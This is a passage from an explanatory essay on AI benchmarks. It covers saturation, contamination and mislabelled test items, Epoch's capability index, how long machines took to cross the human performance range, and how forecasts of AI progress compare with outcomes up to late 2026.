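Keeping the test questions private had no detectable effect, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. If half of public benchmarks saturate and privacy halves the risk, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among four private ones would be one instead of two, but there would still be about a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

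The 31 benchmarks with open answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed choice of answers. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

All of this depends on up-to-date leaderboards, and developers often stop reporting scores on old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500. It warns that a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may also leave out a test because it is expensive or the result looks bad. If the newest models are missing, the index reflects the leading models of an earlier year.

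### Why scores converge

Saturation is good news if the models have mastered the task. High scores can also come from contamination, where the training data included test questions or close copies of them, or from tuning a model to the test's format. Wrong labels can hold all the leading models at the same score below 100%. These causes call for different checks.

| Cause | What one would expect to see | How to check |
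|---|---|---|
| Real mastery | Scores hold on new questions and in other formats | Test the same skill in several ways |
| Contamination | Scores fall on new questions of the same kind | Write questions after the model's training ended |
| Tuning to the test | Scores hold in the familiar format but fall in others | Change the format and keep the skill the same |
| Wrong labels | Strong models agree on answers that the key marks wrong | Have experts review those questions |

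Direct evidence of contamination is common. Akhtar and colleagues cite one study which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. In another study they cite, GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspiciously high accuracy. This suggests that the models had memorised the questions, but it does not show how many they would have got wrong without memorising them.

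In Esposito and Zhang's simple theoretical model, a question best distinguishes the leading AI models when its difficulty is close to their ability. Contamination multiplies the question's usefulness by 1 − z, where z runs from 0 for an unseen question to 1 for a fully exposed one, so a question with z = 0.8 keeps a fifth of its value. They expect easy questions to appear in training data more often than specialists' hard ones. If so, contamination and progress both concentrate the useful information in a small number of difficult questions.

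New questions are the most useful check, but they may be harder than the old ones, which also complicated the comparison of old and new ImageNet photographs. Researchers can control for difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to an older model whose training ended before the original test appeared. If the older model's score drops as much as the new model's, the new questions are probably harder. If only the new model's score drops, contamination or tuning is the more likely cause.

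A developer can tune a model to a benchmark without leaked questions, by training on thousands of similar puzzles or keeping whichever version of the model scores best. A private test set offers limited protection against this because the format is usually public. In the test on recoded ARC puzzles, Gemini 3 used colours that the prompt never mentioned, which showed how well a model can learn a benchmark's format.

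Kiela and colleagues test mastery with Dynabench, a platform where people write questions intended to fool a current model and other people check the answers. In an earlier project of this kind, leading models scored above 90% on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 50% on the project's later rounds. The models had therefore not mastered the task, although the low score exaggerates their weakness because the writers were looking for failures. The method also costs more, at roughly $1.00 per checked example compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary datasets.

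A plateau in scores can have several causes at once. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in software. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed and found that many had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also concluded that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the software. Bad tests therefore lowered scores while exposure raised them, and the plateau was weak evidence of how well models could program. On MMLU, by contrast, experts could mark the faulty questions in a sample and rescore the models without them.

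### What correct answers can still reveal

Two models with the same score on a saturated test may still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts how it will do on hard ones. The researchers classed a benchmark question as easy if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it, and as hard if at least one had missed it. They then had an AI judge compare pairs of solutions, one from a newer model and one from an earlier model whose ability was known. The judge saw only correct solutions to easy questions.

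For 16 newer models, predictions based on these comparisons had 5.3 times less squared error than assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. Predictions based on simple features, such as the length of a solution, were not significantly better than this assumption. The useful information was mostly in the models' reasoning. In programming, cybersecurity and science, hiding the reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold. This limits the method, because companies often keep their models' full reasoning secret.

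The method can extend the life of a benchmark, but it is least reliable when a new type of model appears, which is also when a good measurement would be most valuable. Judges working with models from late 2024 underestimated the first wave of reasoning models in early 2025. The researchers also tested the comparisons in mathematics and science over five half-years, from early 2024 to early 2026. In four of these ten cases, the comparisons did no better than the simple assumption.

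### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show long-term trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore estimates a single ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying formula:

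expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. All models score close to 0% when their ability is far below the difficulty and close to 100% when it is far above.

The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. In this made-up example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1:

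| Model | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 120 |
| Middle | 88% | 50% | 140 |
| New | Not tested | 88% | 160 |

The scale needs a starting point, so we set A's difficulty at 120. The old model scores 50% on A, so its ability is also 120. A score of 88% means a model's ability is 20 points above the test's difficulty, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × 20)) = 0.88. This puts the middle model at 140. It scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty is also 140, and the new model's 88% on B puts it at 160. The new model is therefore 40 points ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common. It would probably score about 98% on A, so scores on A alone could hardly distinguish it from a still better model.

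A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale, which has no maximum, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The slope shows how wide a range of ability a benchmark covers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

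| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but it also saturates sooner. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this trade-off: questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while the same number of questions spread over many difficulties covers a wide range with more noise.

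Scores near the ceiling are a weak basis for estimating ability. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of ability, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7. A few wrong labels could therefore greatly shift an estimate based on a single nearly saturated test. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so every estimate rests partly on scores from the more informative part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

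The index also reduces all abilities to one number. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a model built for one field may get a low value even if it is excellent in that field. Tuning models to popular benchmarks can also inflate the index. Developers may publish only their best scores, but Epoch reduces this problem by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

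There is good evidence that the index still measures something real. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The index explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Both measures come from test tasks, however, so their agreement does not show how useful the models are at work.

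Differences in index scores are harder to interpret than rankings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on the scale comes from the assumed curve. Another curve could fit the benchmark scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them. The essay adds that researchers choose new benchmarks to suit the models available at the time, so a change in how they design tests could look like a change in the pace of progress.

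This matters most for claims that progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain of the leading models nearly doubled starting around April 2024. When they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, they still found acceleration 38% of the time.

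## What the record says about general capability

Many people read the results of 2012 to 2022 as evidence that machines were on their way to general human-level ability. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. Machines reached human level on many benchmarks.
2. Benchmark scores track the abilities the benchmarks are named after, such as recognising objects or understanding English.
3. Those abilities are parts of general capability, or at least they improve for the same reasons.
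4. The trend will continue.

If all four premises are true, machines should eventually match people at most intellectual work. This conclusion depends most on the premise about parts and causes, which is also the hardest to check.

### From scores to abilities

The best objection to the claim that machines reached human level is that the human scores were often too low, because they came from Atari players with two hours' practice or from poorly paid crowdworkers. This no longer matters much for most of the tests, because machine scores kept rising after 2022. A stronger human baseline would usually only delay the date when machines overtook people by a few years. The Atari world records are one exception, since most of them still stood in the latest published comparisons.

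The premise that scores track abilities is less certain. BERT's near-human score on a test of arguments, for example, came almost entirely from cues in the wording. But a shortcut specific to one test does not easily explain why a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on dozens of others that different people wrote. The premise therefore holds fairly well for ranking models, but much less well for judging how good any one model is.

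### Parts or common causes

A human Go champion can also hold a conversation, cook dinner and learn a new card game, so a high Go rating is some evidence of a person's general ability. AlphaGo had a high rating too, but it could do none of those other things. If general capability is a collection of separate abilities, there are very many of them, and the systems of 2012 to 2022 mastered only a few.

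The stronger version of the argument is that these advances had common causes. AlexNet combined a large neural network, a lot of data and graphics processors, and much the same combination then worked for Atari, Go, StarCraft and language. A guess in 2012 that the change in image recognition would spread to other fields would have been right. On this view, a superhuman Go program matters as evidence about the method that produced it.

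One objection is that the common causes may improve performance on only certain kinds of task. Labelled photographs, games, programming and mathematics all give a training program quick and reliable feedback, but a system cannot write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which ones are good. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and companies had deliberately sought improvement.

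Language models learned a great deal from predicting ordinary text, without anyone checking their answers. Progress has also continued on tasks that are hard to score, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. So a lack of automatic checking probably slows progress without stopping it. The forecasts of 2026 differ mainly on how large this slowdown is.

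### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s.

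Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving better sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are very refined and feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that it seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

The paradox could weaken the argument from benchmarks because researchers tend to choose tests that people find impressive. If those are also the tasks that suit computers, success on them is little evidence of ability at other tasks. For example, AlphaGo could choose its moves against Lee Sedol in Seoul, but a DeepMind programmer had to place its stones on the board.

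Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, replies that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each of these boxes:

| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices |

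Across all 400 tasks, human difficulty and machine difficulty are uncorrelated. But researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both or hopeless for both. Excluding those tasks changes the correlation from 0 to −1, which makes the paradox look like a general law.

Moravec's paradox has also failed as a forecast. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines until error rates fell sharply in 2012. The main ideas behind that change dated largely from the 1980s, before Moravec's book. Narayanan concludes that nobody should take comfort from the present clumsiness of robots, since a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics.

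This reply seems right about the strong form of the paradox, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty. If the weaker claim is true, we can't infer that a system that is superhuman at Go is nearly able to do what most people can do, or that a system that cannot fold laundry will not do science.

Instead of the paradox, Narayanan would distinguish closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, from open ones such as law, medicine or scientific research. In January 2026 he considered expert-level reasoning in open domains very much unsolved. AI systems have since proved dozens of previously unproved mathematical theorems, which makes his claim look too sweeping for research. But mathematics is unusual among the sciences because a program can check a proof, so these results do not settle the matter for law or medicine.

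### The moving definition of intelligence

Defenders of AI, in turn, complain that whenever a machine masters something that used to count as a sign of intelligence, critics decide it was only computation. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now known as the AI effect, and a popular joke defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics said it had won by brute force and understood nothing.

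This is partly unfair and partly ordinary learning. Many people once believed that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess at championship level. Deep Blue played at that level and could do nothing else, so it was plainly more reasonable to conclude that chess doesn't require general intelligence than that Deep Blue had it.

Readers can fairly judge critics by whether they stated their standards in advance. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence already discounted skill gained through practice, so someone who accepts it can consistently give little credit to models that score high on ARC puzzles after training on thousands of similar ones. Someone who said in 2015 that passing university exams in dozens of subjects would show general intelligence, and now says it shows nothing, should explain the change.

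Chess, Go and broad exams each turned out to require less than the general intelligence some people thought they needed. The same may well be true of the next impressive test, which should also worry people who would treat success on it as evidence of general intelligence. Measures based on paid work avoid part of this dispute, because whether a client would accept the work does not depend on how anyone defines intelligence.

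### How long machines took to cross the human range

If the trend continues, it matters how quickly machines pass from the level of a beginner to that of the best people. A slow crossing would give society years in which AI is useful but still weaker than experts. AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to date this crossing for several tasks:

| Task | Passed beginners | Reached top human level | Time taken |
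|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports results from five people who tried the task in a web browser without a time limit. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that median. For the upper end of the human range, AI Impacts used annotator A1's error of 5.1%, which a single ResNet network beat in 2015.

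The start and end dates of the crossing both depend on which people are used for comparison. The 2011 contest winner had already beaten the weakest of the five people, with an error of 25.8% against 26%, but no winner beat the strongest, whose error was 11%, until 2014. The best of the well-prepared people whom Shankar and colleagues tested stayed ahead until 2022. The crossing therefore took from one year (2014 to 2015) to eleven (2011 to 2022), although the 2022 comparison also used a different scoring rule.

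The chess figure is less sensitive to the choice of dates. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a chart by Moravec, which gives a rating of about 800 in 1957 without a source. The end date is the year a program, Rybka, reached 2902, above the highest rating any human has had. AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's 1997 win, which was a single match, but the crossing would still have taken 40 years with that end date.

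Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, is similarly careful about the end date for Go. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie in May 2017 were too few to prove that it was the better player. But by October, a new version was winning 89% of its games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, the new one would beat him more than half the time. This assumes that strength is transitive, which is usually safe when nobody is looking for a weakness to exploit.

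The other two cases are less certain. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. He bases the end date on AlphaStar's wins over Komincz, which took place under disputed conditions, so machines may not have reached the top of the human range by 2018. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the starting date is uncertain by about five years, which hardly matters over such a long period. For some other tasks, nobody can date the start because researchers compared machines only with experts, which was a problem for *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

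MMLU is a second case of fast progress. GPT-3 already scored higher than untrained people in 2020, and GPT-4 came close to the expert score in March 2023. This again took about three years, though the expert score is partly guesswork.

Board games took decades and the newer tests only years, partly because work on chess began when computers were extremely slow. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, gives a gain of 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of computing power. If power doubled every 18 months, 49 years allowed about 33 doublings, worth some 1,000 to 2,000 of the 2,100 points between ratings of 800 and 2900. Much of the progress in chess therefore depended on faster hardware, whereas fast processors and a million labelled photographs already existed when AlexNet arrived.

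Grace argued in 2015 that the slow crossings of the human range were mildly reassuring. If each narrow skill passes through the range gradually, and at a different time from the others, then a system that combines many skills should not jump from the level of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. But Grace also suggested that AI that worked more like a brain might cross the range faster. People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests, and by a rough extrapolation, doubling a brain's size might add 300 Elo points, at least five times what chess programs gain from doubling their hardware. This estimate is very weak because it extends a modest correlation to a brain about seven standard deviations larger than average, and Grace called the underlying correlations problematic.

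The total time AI takes to cross the human range may be the wrong measure of warning time. Go programs spent decades in the human range, then took only four years to go from needing a large head start against a top professional to winning without one. Few people outside the field would have noticed anything before the last few months. The ImageNet and MMLU cases suggest that, once the methods, data and money are in place, people should plan for a few years of warning on any single skill. The warning could be longer for work that needs many skills together.

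### Forecasts and what happened

Most guesses published before AlphaGo overestimated how long computers would take to beat the best Go players. After Deep Blue won in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose search method the leading programs used, guessed about ten years. In January 2015 Grace looked at the ratings and wrote that Go programs were "getting close". AlphaGo beat Fan Hui nine months later. In this case, extending the trend in ratings worked better than expert intuition.

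Many people underestimated AI progress on particular tests, but some early researchers badly overestimated how soon general ability would follow. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do.

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, asking when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In a separate question, they asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

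| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The answers are hard to take at face value. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could also do every occupation, yet the two dates are about 70 to 100 years apart. The wording of the questions evidently changed the forecast far more than anything that happened between 2016 and 2023. The change from 2022 to 2023 is more informative because the questions stayed the same. In that year, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier.

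The median respondent to the 2016 survey also expected machines to outperform professional games testers on all Atari games by around 2025. Agent57 beat the usual human baseline on all of the games in 2020, but that baseline is weak.

The best-documented miss concerns MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were the first results:

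| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google announced on the day the forecast closed. The forecasters had not expected a score of 52% until June 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly high. The forecast would have looked much better if Google had announced Minerva a day later, but by June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, against a forecast of 21%. MATH-500, a subset of MATH, is now saturated.

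Weak incentives could explain part of the miss, but probably not most of it. The average payout was about $80 per benchmark. Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to a group with a strong record, and in its forecast for 2026 the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

Progress was slower than forecasters expected on only one benchmark, which measured resistance to deliberate attack. This is consistent with KataGo, which played far better on average than in the worst case.

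Forecasters can do better when they have recent results to work from. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following year. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, which is about as good as one can hope for from two questions. But a paid forecasting market missed badly on MMLU for a second time, with a median forecast of 72.5% when GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

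A more recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a forecast failed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November the highest estimate was 27 hours, on a new, harder set of tasks. As far as the two sets are comparable, the January forecast was only a little low.

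### Evidence since 2022

The argument from benchmarks implied a prediction that could easily have failed. If the successes of 2012 to 2022 came from narrow tricks, later models should have done badly on broad tests and on real work. Four measures help check whether they did.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
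| METR's 50% time horizon | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The latest index value comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The leading score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so an increase of 24 points in 15 months is faster than the trend. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam and the labour index come from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam is the least surprising of the four because access to tools accounts for some of it and the exam's questions all have definite answers.

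The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring what people mean by general capability. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often reviewers judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. That rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is strong evidence that the gains on benchmarks extended to real work. The best agent still did worse than the professional on almost three in five projects. The index also covers only projects that a client could describe in a written brief and hand over, which leaves out much of what employees do.

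Models with similar scores on a broad index can differ greatly in how much work they complete. GPT-6 Astra's Epoch score of 169 was only five points below Claude Fable 5.2's, but it completed about 21% of the freelance projects, half as many as Claude Fable 5.2.

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of about 170 hours by autumn 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours by autumn 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a working year in mid-2030. These extrapolations assume that the horizon means the same thing at every length. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the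 choice of tasks.

Time horizons depend even more on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond software and research. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were about 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming, though they were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving improved much more slowly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the software chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

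Results from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks in the software that runs its models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with projections from benchmarks. For the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, Naam's projection for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

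The gap is real, but the ratio of 133 probably exaggerates it. Naam derived the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from Epoch's index. That is about as long as the 50% horizon METR measured in November, and an 80% horizon must be shorter than a 50% one. A second comparison, using figures for the same models at each company, gives ratios of 33 and 41. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible or badly described, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of a company's tasks cannot be done as stated, even a perfect worker would not score above 80%.

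METR's newest tests include work that calls for judgment, and models are weaker at it than at programming. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that, within a year, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations.

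### A few years or much longer

People who expect general AI within a few years give most weight to AI's contribution to its own development. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems speed up research, the trend could steepen.

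There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

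People who expect a longer wait can accept all the scores. They can point out that the fastest gains came on tasks where a computer can check the answer, that agents are much less reliable on the work companies assign them, and that people still choose the research questions and judge the results. Narayanan adds that new technology spreads slowly even after it works. Factories took about 40 years to switch from steam to electric power, and Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

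The forecasting record supports the first group on benchmarks, where forecasts of slow progress have repeatedly been wrong, but less so on general capability, where the early confident predictions were wrong by decades. Forecasts that place high-level machine intelligence in the late 2040s now look too cautious, because they were made before scores rose on the Remote Labor Index and before agents could work for hours without help. Confidence in 2027 or 2028 seems premature as long as the best agent falls short on most freelance projects. The case for a long wait will be much weaker if the score on the Remote Labor Index passes 80% within the next year or so and models begin to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use. If progress on both stalls while scores in mathematics and programming keep rising, the common causes of the last decade's progress probably apply to fewer abilities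 than the benchmarks suggested.
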